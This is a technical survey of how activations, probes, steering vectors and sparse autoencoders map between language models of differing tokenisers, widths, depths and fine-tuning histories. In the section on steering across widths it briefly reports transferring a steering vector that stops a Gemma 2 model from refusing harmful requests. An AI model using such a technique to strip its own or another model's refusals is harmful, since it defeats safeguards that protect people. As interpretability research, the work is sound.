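Model A starts with a vector specific to "1989". At the "9" position, model B starts with the same vector it uses for any other "9", so attention has to bring in the "198" from the previous position. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) credits a 2022 study with the idea that early layers reassemble split words. That study found neurons that respond to "Libertarian" when it is split into "Libert" and "arian".

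Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, swapped activations between paired inputs to find where a model combines the pieces of a split word. In Llama-2-7B this happens at layer 1, where attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece's own vector. Across twelve models from eight families, the process took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, the usual method today, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position. A comparison in the first few layers can therefore pair a complete word with an incomplete one even when the text windows match exactly.

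Later on, the split may become an advantage, because it in effect gives model B an extra step to process the year. Model B computes activations for "198" at every layer, and attention at "9" can use them, whereas model A has only one position for the whole number.

Tokens that cover the same text can also imply different things about what follows. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) gives the example of a tokeniser with "World" in its vocabulary. If the tokens so far are "Hello" and "Worl", the next letter can't be "d", because the tokeniser would then have used "World". A model trained on such sequences can learn this, but a character-level model's tokens don't carry that information.

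One could easily check how much these differences matter by computing the angles separately for windows with one token in both models and for longer windows. Since 93% of the SharedSAE windows were single tokens, a map could fit well overall but poorly for split words. Ognev and colleagues report that agreement was only slightly lower for rare words, which is encouraging, but rarity is only a rough proxy for how many tokens a word is split into.

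### Does a shared vocabulary make models easier to map?

Gorbett and Jana tested this with generated text in a paper previously titled *Characterizing Linear Alignment Across Language Models*. They fitted an affine map from a source model's final activations to a target model's, then used the target's output matrix to choose each next token. Two language models graded the answers to 100 prompts from 1 to 10. Large models running normally scored about 6.5 to 7.

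Vocabulary overlap in the table is the number of tokens in both vocabularies divided by the number in at least one. Token agreement is the share of tokens that match at the same position when both tokenisers split the same text.

| Source and target | Vocabulary overlap | Token agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.93 | 4.47 |
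| Mistral-Nemo to Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 4.21 |
| Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 4.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B to Mistral-Nemo | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Mistral-Nemo to Gemma-3-27B | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.83 |

Across 23 pairs of larger models, the score correlated at 0.90 with token agreement and at 0.82 with vocabulary overlap. Gorbett and Jana conclude that success depends on two factors, tokeniser compatibility and the size of the source model.

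They describe successful pairs as having token agreement of at least 0.67 and failures as having at most 0.24, but Mistral-Nemo to Llama succeeded at 0.64 and Qwen2.5-14B to Mistral-Nemo failed at 0.67. The Qwen failure is especially hard to explain with either measure, because both are the same in either direction and the opposite direction worked well. It also doesn't fit their observation that strong-to-weak maps work better, since the Qwen model is, if anything, the stronger of the two.

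The correlation mostly reflects a gap between two groups. Among the 11 successful pairs it is only about 0.4.

All six failures with low overlap had Gemma-3 or Mistral-7B as the target, and neither model appears in any successful pair, so something else about those two models could explain the failures. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* has a similar problem, because its nineteen models fall into only seven tokeniser groups, which largely coincide with model families.

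A shared tokeniser is not enough. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B split text identically, but the map between them still produced poor answers. Gorbett and Jana blame the limited capacity of small source models. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 4.00 on its own but 1.18 through Llama's output matrix. The task also matters, because in longer answers each bad token becomes part of the input for the next. On multiple-choice questions, which need only one letter, Llama-3.2-1B got 36% right through the larger model's output matrix and 42% on its own.

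There is still good reason to think that overlap helps at the final layer. The activation there determines the next token, so after "In" it has to favour "1989" in one model and "198" in the other. If the target's output matrix then produces "198", the source model has to continue from a piece that its own tokeniser would not normally place before a "9". Overlap could also help by reducing the number of bad training pairs, since character-offset pairing produces more of them when the tokenisers disagree more often. That effect would reflect a flaw in how the map is fitted rather than a difference between the models.

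Both reasons apply less strongly to middle layers. Gorbett and Jana tested other layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and found zero accuracy in all but the last one or two. They conclude that the models are compatible only near the output. However, they describe sending the mapped activations straight to the target's output matrix, skipping its remaining layers. Even the target's own middle-layer activations would often fail that test. When Zhou and colleagues inserted rotated activations and ran the remaining layers, they found that content transferred.

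Testing whether overlap causes success would require training models that differ only in their tokenisers. *TokSuite* (2025) comes close to this design. It gives tokens that occur in several vocabularies the same initial embeddings in every model, which makes it easier to attribute differences in behaviour to the tokeniser. However, this complicates a study of angles, because models with more shared tokens also start with more of their coordinates in common. Fitting a map before measuring the angles would reduce that problem.

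### Changing only the tokeniser

One pretraining study varied only the tokeniser, though to answer a different question. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 billion-parameter models, some on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokeniser had 64,000 entries, but they built the tokenisers from text in 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. A tokeniser that covers fewer languages has more entries for each, so it splits words into fewer pieces.

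Each bilingual model was scored by how often a sentence and its translation were each other's closest match. Tokenisers that covered fewer languages generally gave higher scores, mainly in layers 0 to 8 of 16. In the later layers, scores were high with every tokeniser. The English-German score first reached 90% at layer 13 with the 419-language tokeniser and at layer 10 with the two-language one. The trend wasn't perfectly regular, and Chinese scored lower with the two-language tokeniser than with the five-language one.

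Better tokenisers also produce better models, but about three quarters of the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for model quality. The benefit of adding English to the training data hardly changed with the tokeniser, so closer representations did not lead to more useful sharing between the languages. Each configuration had only one random seed, but the main pattern appeared in all four language pairs.

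These comparisons are between two languages within one model, where both sets of activations have the same coordinates and no map is needed, so they don't measure how well one model maps onto another. However, they suggest that the tokeniser affects how early in the network a sentence's meaning forms, which fits the evidence that early layers reassemble split words. Two models with the same number of layers but different tokenisers may therefore match best at different depths, and comparing layer 10 of one with layer 10 of the other could understate how much they share.

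## When widths, depths or architectures differ

Qwen3-4B has width 2,560 and Llama-3.1-8B has width 4,096. A basis U for a subspace of Qwen's representation space therefore has 2,560 rows, while a basis V for a subspace of Llama's has 4,096, so the product UᵀV used to compute principal angles is undefined. Software stops with an error, which is safer than the meaningless angles it returns when two widths happen to match. Forcing the shapes to agree removes the error but doesn't make the angles meaningful.

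### Padding and cutting

Appending 1,536 zeros to every vector in U makes the product computable, but the placement of the zeros is arbitrary and the angle depends on it. Suppose model A has width 2 and leading direction (0.6, 0.8), and model B has width 3 and leading direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The angle between them is 61° if the zero goes at the end of A's direction, making it (0.6, 0.8, 0), and 0° if it goes at the front.

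Keeping only the first 2,560 coordinates of V gives the same product as padding U with zeros at the end, because those zeros would multiply the deleted coordinates. But the shortened columns of V are no longer orthonormal, and orthonormalising them again with a QR factorisation makes the subspaces look closer. For two unrelated 256-dimensional subspaces, the expected mean squared cosine rises from 256/4,096 ≈ 0.06 to 256/2,560 = 0.10.

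Padding is harmless if a fitted rotation follows it, as in Saha and colleagues' consensus space, because fitting the rotation determines where each direction goes.

In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) compared padding with a fitted map, using weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned an image model on eight classification tasks, recorded how its weights changed, and added those changes to a wider image model. Zero-padding changed the wider model's average accuracy by −0.26 percentage points, much like the +0.24 from adding random numbers. Fitted maps raised it by 5.8 to 10.7 points, depending on how many images were used for the fit. Fine-tuning the wider model directly raised it by 31.6 points, so the maps recovered up to about a third of that gain.

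### Rectangular maps

For activations, Rinaldi and colleagues use a matrix T with one row per dimension of the narrower model A and one column per dimension of the wider model B. Its rows are orthonormal, so TTᵀ = I. They compute T as in the square Procrustes case, by taking the singular value decomposition X_AᵀX_B = UΣVᵀ and setting T = UVᵀ. The only difference is that V now has 2,560 columns of length 4,096.

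Mapping from the narrow model A to the wide model B, xT preserves every length and angle. The mapped activations span a 2,560-dimensional subspace of B's space and have no component along the 1,536 directions orthogonal to it. Mapping back, yTᵀ discards those 1,536 directions, even though they can have high variance in B. If the anchors determine the whole map, these are exactly the directions in B whose scores are uncorrelated with every unit of A, since X_AᵀX_Bw = 0 for any w perpendicular to the columns of V.

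The formula also optimises a different quantity when mapping from wide to narrow. From narrow to wide, it minimises the squared error, because the mapped activations have the same total length whatever T is. From wide to narrow, that length depends on which directions T keeps, and the formula maximises covariance with the target. Suppose A has a single unit with score x, and B has two units with scores 10n + x and x, where n is unrelated noise with the same variance as x. B's second unit matches A perfectly, but both units have the same covariance with x, so the formula weights them equally and 96% of the variance in the result is noise.

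The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of U_AᵀTU_B, where U_A and U_B are the two bases. These angles are best thought of as lying in the wider space, where A's mapped basis is still orthonormal. Projecting B's basis into A shortens it, and rescaling it to unit length then hides a real difference. For example, if T = (1, 0) and B's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the angle to A's only direction is 53° in the wider space. After projection and rescaling, the angle is 0°, because projection removes the part that A cannot represent.

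The earlier rule for moving a probe through a general linear map M used M⁻¹, which doesn't exist when M is rectangular. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fit two maps separately by ridge regression, M from A to B and N from B to A. A steering vector u moves to Mᵀu. A probe with weights w moves to Nw, because x_A ≈ x_B N implies x_A w ≈ x_B Nw. They tested this on three models of about 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance performance, while transferred steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own. Steering vectors transferred less well than probes in 11 of 12 combinations of model pair and concept. Some of that gap may come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts used for the concepts.

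### Reducing both models to one dimension

One can also reduce each model's representations to their leading D principal components and fit a square rotation between them. This discards directions from both models based only on variance, so it can remove a low-variance direction that both models share and keep a high-variance direction that only one model has.

The number of directions compared, k, then has to stay well below D. At k = D, the rotation maps one entire reduced space onto the other, so every angle is zero for any two models. With D = 100 and k = 60, at least 20 of the 60 angles are zero. The chance level for the mean squared cosine is k/D, which is 0.6 here, not 60/4,096.

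A test in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* gives some idea of how much a small D can weaken steering. It mapped word directions from four language models into the 1,024-dimensional image patches of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Adding the mapped direction made the model name the new object in 87% of tests when the map used every available dimension, and in 74% when it used 300.

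None of this is needed for subspaces of different dimensions that lie in the same space, such as a line and a plane in one model. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, use the principal angles to define a distance between such subspaces. It is in effect the distance from the smaller subspace to the nearest subspace of its own dimension inside the larger one. Embedding both subspaces in a larger space in the same way, for instance by adding the same zero coordinates to both, does not change this distance. This does not justify padding one model to match the width of another, because the two models' coordinates were unrelated to begin with.

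### Steering across widths within a family

Two 2025 papers reused steering vectors between models of different widths from the same family. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map between models without running any text through them. Models in one family share a tokeniser, so the researchers paired the output vectors of 100,000 tokens and fitted the map by least squares. They then applied it to hidden-layer steering vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. Vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did. This suggests that hidden layers keep roughly the same coordinates as the output vectors, which is plausible when every layer adds to one residual stream.

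The Gemma 2 models' token vectors were much less similar, and the steering tests covered only Llama 3 and GPT-2. But Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, found that steering vectors can also be transferred from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one with an affine map fitted to activations on ten million tokens. A vector that stops the smaller model from refusing harmful requests worked about as well in the larger model as the larger model's own vector. So similar token vectors don't seem necessary for steering vectors to transfer.

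Bello and colleagues describe the transfer as mapping a steering vector v to Av + p, where p is the map's constant offset. Including p is a problem because a steering vector is a difference between two averages, so the offset should cancel, leaving Av. Adding p pushes the target model in the same direction whatever behaviour is being steered. Steering with p alone would show how much this matters.

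Their other evidence is weaker than it looks. They took sparse autoencoders for the two models and fitted the smaller model's dictionary as a linear function of the larger one's. The error had a norm of about 114, far below the error for random matrices. But if the 16,384 dictionary directions have length one, as is usual, the whole dictionary has a norm of only √16,384 = 128, and a regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would leave an error of about 113 by chance. The random matrices presumably gave larger errors because their entries were much larger. The result therefore isn't evidence that the two dictionaries are linearly related, although the steering results don't depend on it.

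### Which layer to compare with which

Models of different widths usually also differ in number of layers. The simplest rule is to match layers by relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker chose a depth of about 0.44 in advance, which is layer 14 of 32 in two models and layer 21 of 48 in the third. In a later sweep, probes at these layers came within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer. Chen and colleagues paired layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 model with layer 33 of the larger, both a little over three quarters of the way through.

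Matching layers by relative depth makes less sense when the models perform different tasks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* moved word directions from 87% depth in language models to 73% depth in image classifiers. In the opposite direction, it went from 73% depth in the classifiers to 53% in the language models.

An alternative is to compute the similarity of every pair of layers and take the highest score. Models with 32 and 48 layers have 1,536 pairs. If every pair had a true score of 0.30 and a sampling error of 0.05, the highest of 1,536 independent estimates would average about 0.47. The estimates aren't independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but even if the pairs behaved like only 20 independent ones, the highest score would average 0.39.

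The fix is to choose the pair on one set of inputs and report its score on another. The shuffled control must also repeat the whole search, because comparing the best real score with an average shuffled score would favour the real one. Bello and colleagues chose the layers for their refusal test by searching for ones where steering worked in both models, which makes success more likely than at a layer fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues got a somewhat better result at their chosen layer than at a fixed one, though some of that difference may be because the chosen layer really is better.

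A search for the best-matching layers can also find a match that arises because the models received the same input. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared five language models in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* and found the closest agreement at the embedding layer, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.93 between the models' tables of distances. They attribute this to the models receiving the same words. An unrestricted search would have picked that layer and missed everything the models compute afterwards.

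Many-to-many matching avoids choosing a single pair of layers. Bello and colleagues mention mapping all the source model's layers to one target layer, which would help if one model does in several layers what the other does in one. This also gives the map many more input coordinates. The 26 layers of the smaller Gemma 2 model have 59,904 coordinates in total, and with fewer anchors than that, a linear map could fit almost anything.

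A crude correspondence between layers is sometimes enough. Rinaldi and colleagues transferred weight changes from a 12-layer image model to a 24-layer one by inserting an average of two neighbouring layers after each original layer, and they used a separate map to handle the difference in width. The stretched model had only 8.5% accuracy by itself, but the weight changes it supplied raised the target's accuracy from 73.6% to 80.2%.

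### A few very large activations

Even when two models have the same width and depth, their leading components may not describe the same kind of thing. Many transformers have massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few positions, usually the first token of a text. These are linked to attention sinks, tokens that receive attention from later positions almost regardless of content.

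Suppose one token in 100 has the value 1,000 at some coordinate and the others have values near zero there. That coordinate has variance 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If each of the other 4,095 coordinates has variance 0.25, their total variance is about 1,024. The one large coordinate then accounts for 91% of the variance and becomes the first principal component.

Real models can be more extreme. Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the middle layers of ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that the first component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. Two models that both produce a spike at the start of every text would match almost perfectly along this component. The smallest principal angle would be close to zero, CKA would be close to 1, and a map that matched nothing else could explain 97% of the variance. Shuffling whole texts wouldn't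 lower these scores much, because first tokens would still be paired with first tokens.

Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. A fitted map could fail in the same way, so it makes sense to report its error with and without that component.

Leaving out the first position helps in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut the first component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Removing the first component works more generally. When Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries with it removed, 73–99.5% of the 50 most important features in the affected models reappeared in a second dictionary for the same model, up from 4–39.5%. Before the removal, different runs had been rebuilding the same dominant component from different features. Anyone matching feature dictionaries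 between models should probably remove this component first.

Averaging over tokens spreads the problem to whole texts. This is why *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, first released in August 2026, found cosines of about 1.000 between unrelated words. If the first token contributes a fixed vector of length 1,000 and three others contribute unrelated vectors of length 10, the cosine between two such averages is about 0.9997. The study excluded the first position in the models where this happened.

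### Moving activation states between architectures

The study used three decoder-only language models (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) and FLAN-T5-base, whose encoder lets each token attend to both earlier and later tokens. It compared Qwen2 with FLAN-T5, with trained weights and with random weights.

| Middle-layer measure | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
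| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

By the first two measures, training made the models far less alike. The paper attributes this to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. That is probably part of the explanation, but the sample was also tiny, at most 48 words. With many more dimensions than inputs, even two sets of independent noise have a high CKA, and a rotation can align them almost exactly. This would mostly inflate the scores of untrained networks, which spread their activations over many directions, and have little effect on trained networks with a few dominant coordinates. The untrained models' high scores may therefore be an artifact of the small sample.

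The study's next experiment used small neural networks, each trained to map middle-layer activations from one model to another. For each of 20 new questions, a map was correct if its output was closest to the target model's activation for the same question. Maps between decoder-only models were correct 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The map from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 was correct 5% of the time.

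The final test inserted a mapped activation into the target model after the word "Answer:" and generated 25 tokens. It counted as a success if the resulting text was closer to the original question than to the other 19.

| Source and target | Correct activation | Activation from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |

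The one positive result is fragile. It rests on 7 successes in 30 trials, with a corrected p-value of 0.047. The test treated the trials as independent, but they were 10 questions repeated three times each, so the seven successes could come from as few as three questions. The texts counted as successes were also usually related to the question without answering it. For example, an activation for "What is the square of 9?" led to a calculation of a triangle's area.

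The failures for Mistral are hard to interpret too. The mapped vectors seem to have represented whole questions, whereas the target model normally has the state of a single token at that point. The paper itself lists model size, instruction tuning, the choice of layer and 4-bit storage as possible causes. The results do show that a map can find the right question half the time even when inserting its output has no measurable effect.

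### Five architectures and a weakest pair

In October 2026, Gabriel and colleagues compared five models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Four were transformers, from the Qwen, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo families. The fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model with no attention. It compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size instead of looking back at earlier tokens.

The researchers wrote two sets of 200 short texts and compared the models on 160 from each set, excluding code and non-English texts. They averaged the activations over tokens, rotated those of all five models into the consensus space described earlier, and tried to match each held-out text's representation in one model to its representation in another. Qwen and Mamba were the weakest pair, with accuracies just under 0.80 in both directions on the first set. Chance was 0.03, so even this pair shared a good deal.

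Which pair comes last depends on the measure, however. Mamba and OLMo agreed least often on which text was the nearest neighbour, though still at 35 to 43 times the chance rate. With unconstrained linear maps, the best result of all, 0.97, was between Mamba and SmolLM2. Mamba clearly isn't incompatible with transformers, and the evidence that Qwen poses any special difficulty is weak.

Gabriel and colleagues found that accuracy stopped rising once they kept 200 components per model. They first attributed this plateau to the number of dimensions the models share, but withdrew that interpretation because the plateau reflected the sample size. Each fit used only 128 training texts, which span at most 127 dimensions after centring, so every further component had zero variance.

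Their conclusion that the middle layers of these models are individual is also doubtful. They based it on rotations finding the right text only 26–40% of the time in those layers, compared with 56–67% for unconstrained linear maps. But two components held 98–99.8% of the variance in the middle layers of all four transformers, against 10–20% in Mamba. In three of the transformers, the first token also had the largest activation for every text, and the averages included it. Massive activations could easily explain why rotations did worse, because a rotation cannot shrink a dominant component and an unconstrained map can. Repeating the fit without the first token would test this. Rotations did work well in the middle layers of the single-language models described earlier.

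Results are more encouraging for video classifiers with very different designs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* fitted rotations between transformers and a convolutional network, which processes video with small sliding filters. It then used these rotations to transfer directions for actions left out of the fit. The intended action became the target network's top prediction in 48–68% of clips, compared with at most 0.2% for a rotation fitted to shuffled actions. The networks had learned the same action labels, which probably made them easier to match than models with different tasks.

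### Models with several residual streams

Some newer transformers have several parallel residual streams instead of one. *GHC* (2026) describes one such architecture, hyper-connections, in which each token has n streams, usually no more than four. The state at one position is an n × d matrix. Each layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, writes its output back to them in varying amounts, and mixes them with one another. In the dynamic version, the weights depend on the current state.

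In such a model, "the activation" could mean one stream, a layer's weighted sum of the streams, or all the streams joined into a vector of length nd. The streams within one model share coordinates because the layers add them together. But stream 2 in one model need not correspond to stream 2 in another, since reordering the streams and adjusting the mixing weights to match leaves the outputs unchanged.

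Using one stream to represent the whole state is risky. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, switched off two at a time, and restored one of them to see how much of the damage it repaired. With streams 1 and 3 switched off, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage on average and restoring stream 1 repaired 67%, even though the two streams were fairly similar by CKA. The difference could be larger in models like those in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), which trains different streams on different objectives.

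Joining the streams loses no information but needs far more data. Two models, each with four streams of width 4,096, have 32,768 columns in total, so with fewer inputs than that, some canonical correlations would be forced to equal 1. Rotating the joined vector also allows more freedom than the architecture justifies, because the rotation can turn each stream differently. The weighted sum that a layer reads is probably the best starting point because it has the ordinary width d and is what the layer computes with, although it leaves out whatever the streams hold for later layers. Peng and colleagues studied only one model, so it is not yet known how well any of these choices would align two separately trained models.

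## Fine-tuned models that keep their base model's coordinates

Most of these difficulties disappear when one model is fine-tuned from the other. The fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights, so at first their activation spaces are the same and the correct map between them is the identity matrix. The identity remains a good map if fine-tuning doesn't rotate the residual stream as a whole.

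### Why training has little reason to rotate the stream

Consider a toy model with one token embedding u and one output vector w. Its only output is the score u · w, which stays the same if u and w turn together. Suppose u = (2, 1) and w = (1, 3). The gradient for u is proportional to w and the gradient for w is proportional to u, so up to a common factor they are (1, 3) and (2, 1). A slight rotation of the whole space would move u along (−1, 2) and w along (−3, 1). The overlap between the gradient and this rotation is

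(1, 3) · (−1, 2) + (2, 1) · (−3, 1) = 5 − 5 = 0.

This cancellation is general. Rotating the stream doesn't change the loss, so the loss has no slope in that direction and gradient descent doesn't push the weights along it. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, doesn't either, because a rotation doesn't change their overall size.

The argument is weaker for Adam, because its first step moves every weight by about the same amount, however large the gradient. In the example, it moves both u and w along (1, 1), and the overlap with the rotation is 1 − 2 = −1. Adam can therefore rotate the stream a little as a side effect. But further rotation doesn't lower the loss, and fine-tuning usually takes fewer steps than pretraining, at lower learning rates. The normalisation gains also limit rotation. They leave only signed permutations as exact symmetries, and gradual training can't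 get from one to another without passing through weights that compute a different function.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, argue that optimisers tend to drift along a rotation symmetry, though they mean a symmetry within a layer, not one of the residual stream. They say that a rotation of size η produces a squared change in the weights of order η², whereas altering the singular values produces a change of order η. But any change of size η has a squared size of order η². Their argument shows that a rotation would do no harm, but it doesn't explain why the optimiser would make one.

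None of this proves that fine-tuning preserves coordinates. Sweeney likewise presents preservation as a regularity of standard fine-tuning and not as a theorem.

### Ancestry matters more than the name

Two models can have the same width and tokeniser without sharing coordinates. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B come from one developer, have width 1,536 and split text in essentially the same way, but they were pretrained separately. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is from another developer, but its weights derive from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which derives from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

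Sweeney tested whether activations reveal this ancestry. The method runs the same texts through two models, correlates every coordinate of one with every coordinate of the other, and finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total absolute correlation. Retention is the share of coordinates whose partner has the same index. For the DeepSeek model it was:

| Compared with | Retention |
|---|---|
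| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (its parent) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B (separate pretraining) | 0.2% |

The last figure is about 3 coordinates out of 1,536, and a random matching would keep one on average.

Retention was also 100% between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-360M and Llama-3.2-1B. It stayed at 100% after continued pretraining of TinyLlama v1.1 on maths and code, or on Chinese. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Math version it was 96.2%, so 58 coordinates changed partner. Many of these changes may be noise. On one set of texts the matching flipped the sign of 29 coordinates, but none of those flips recurred on all four sets.

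Sweeney found that few coordinates matched consistently across several kinds of text when the models came from separate pretraining runs: 3.1% for the 0.5B versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, 1.0% for the 1.5B versions, and 0.5% for two TinyLlama models. A coordinate's match in the other model may have a different index, so the identity map may be wrong even for these few.

### High retention with different activations

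Retention can be high even when activations have changed a lot, because a coordinate counts as retained if the matching pairs it with its old index rather than another. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Math version, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30.

To see what this means for the identity map, rescale every coordinate in both models to mean zero and variance one. If r is the average correlation between coordinates with the same index, then using the base model's activation to predict the fine-tuned model's explains a share 2r − 1 of the variance. Below r = 0.5, this is worse than predicting the average. Sweeney's correlations give these rough values:

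| Models | Same-index correlation | Variance the identity would explain |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama v1.1 and its Math/Code version | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| TinyLlama v1.1 and its Chinese version | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math | 0.30 | −0.40 |

For Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sweeney measured the explained variance directly and got −0.97, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01.

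A negative value can also arise because fine-tuning changed what the model computes for each input, even if the coordinates haven't moved. In that case, a fitted rotation might not do much better than the identity, so the useful comparison is between the two. Sweeney made this comparison by moving several tools between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Math version, including an adapter (a small set of extra weights) trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

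| Transfer | Identity | Fitted rotation | For reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, Math to base (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.3% | 54.9% without it |
| Adapter, base to Math (accuracy) | 65.4% | 65.3% | 63.0% without it |
| Steering vector, base to Math (effect) | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.72 for Math's own |
| Steering vector, Math to base (effect) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 1.43 for base's own |
| Sparse autoencoder, base to Math (variance missed) | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.33 for Math's own |

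The rotation clearly helped in only one of the five cases. Without rotation, the steering vectors had about two thirds of the effect of the target model's own vectors. The unrotated sparse autoencoder missed twice as much variance as Math's own autoencoder, but rotating made it worse than predicting the average. This is odd because the fit could have returned the identity. A likely reason is that Procrustes fits mostly match the high-variance directions, while the autoencoder also depends on lower-variance ones.

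Weight averaging provides cleaner evidence. Sweeney fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B to sort news articles by topic and another on Yelp reviews, then averaged their weights without aligning them. The average still classified 91.2% of news articles correctly. When Sweeney first relabelled one copy's coordinates without changing its outputs, the average's accuracy fell to 27.0%, close to guessing among four topics. Fitting a signed permutation to realign the copies restored accuracy to 91.3%. The original average could hardly have worked if the two copies had used different coordinates.

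### Sparse autoencoders on chat models

A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model encodes and decodes activations in that model's coordinates, so it should fail on a fine-tuned model whose coordinates have rotated, just as sparse autoencoders failed when transferred between separately trained Pythia models.

An informal 2024 experiment found much better transfer from base models to their chat versions. It replaced a chat model's middle-layer activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-0.5B, the base model's autoencoder did almost as well as one trained on the chat model.

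The autoencoders failed in two cases. The first was on unusually long activations, mostly at the start-of-text token and at line breaks. The main results exclude these activations, which made up under 1% of the total. Training the Mistral autoencoder on another 5 million tokens fixed the problem, while training one from scratch took 800 million. The second case was Gemma v1 2B, where the autoencoders did not transfer at all. Its base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount, so autoencoders may not always transfer between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

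In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2–3% added by switching from the base model to the chat model.

Small changes in activations don't fully explain why a base model's autoencoder works on a fine-tuned model. Galichin and colleagues found that, on identical web text, the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9 for 13–17% of tokens. The base autoencoder still reconstructed the chat activations for these tokens, with an error of 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, but it used a partly different set of features. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in at least one, was between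 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features per token, the two would share 18 to 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features become active and doesn't need to create new ones.

The error ratio and the feature overlap are both weaker evidence than they appear. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of 20% of their squared length, so any autoencoder with a squared error below that gets an error ratio below 1. The feature overlap lacks a baseline. An autoencoder that activates 100 of 65,536 features may activate many different ones after any sizeable change to its input, and the test used tokens selected for large changes. Adding a random vector as large as the fine-tuning change to the base activation would show how much of the turnover is specific to fine-tuning.

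Feature drift can change the principal angles between base and chat subspaces even when the coordinates stay fixed. If the chat model uses some existing directions more often and others less, the variances along those directions change, which can change the leading principal components. A raw angle between the two subspaces then reflects a real change in what the model represents.

### How a shared dictionary can misreport what is new

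A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once. Each entry has one activation level, f, that both models share, and a separate direction for each model, d_base and d_chat, so the method doesn't require shared coordinates. When d_base shrinks to zero during training, researchers have treated the entry as a concept that only the chat model has.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that many such entries are artefacts. The standard training objective adds the penalty

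f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

which can cause two errors.

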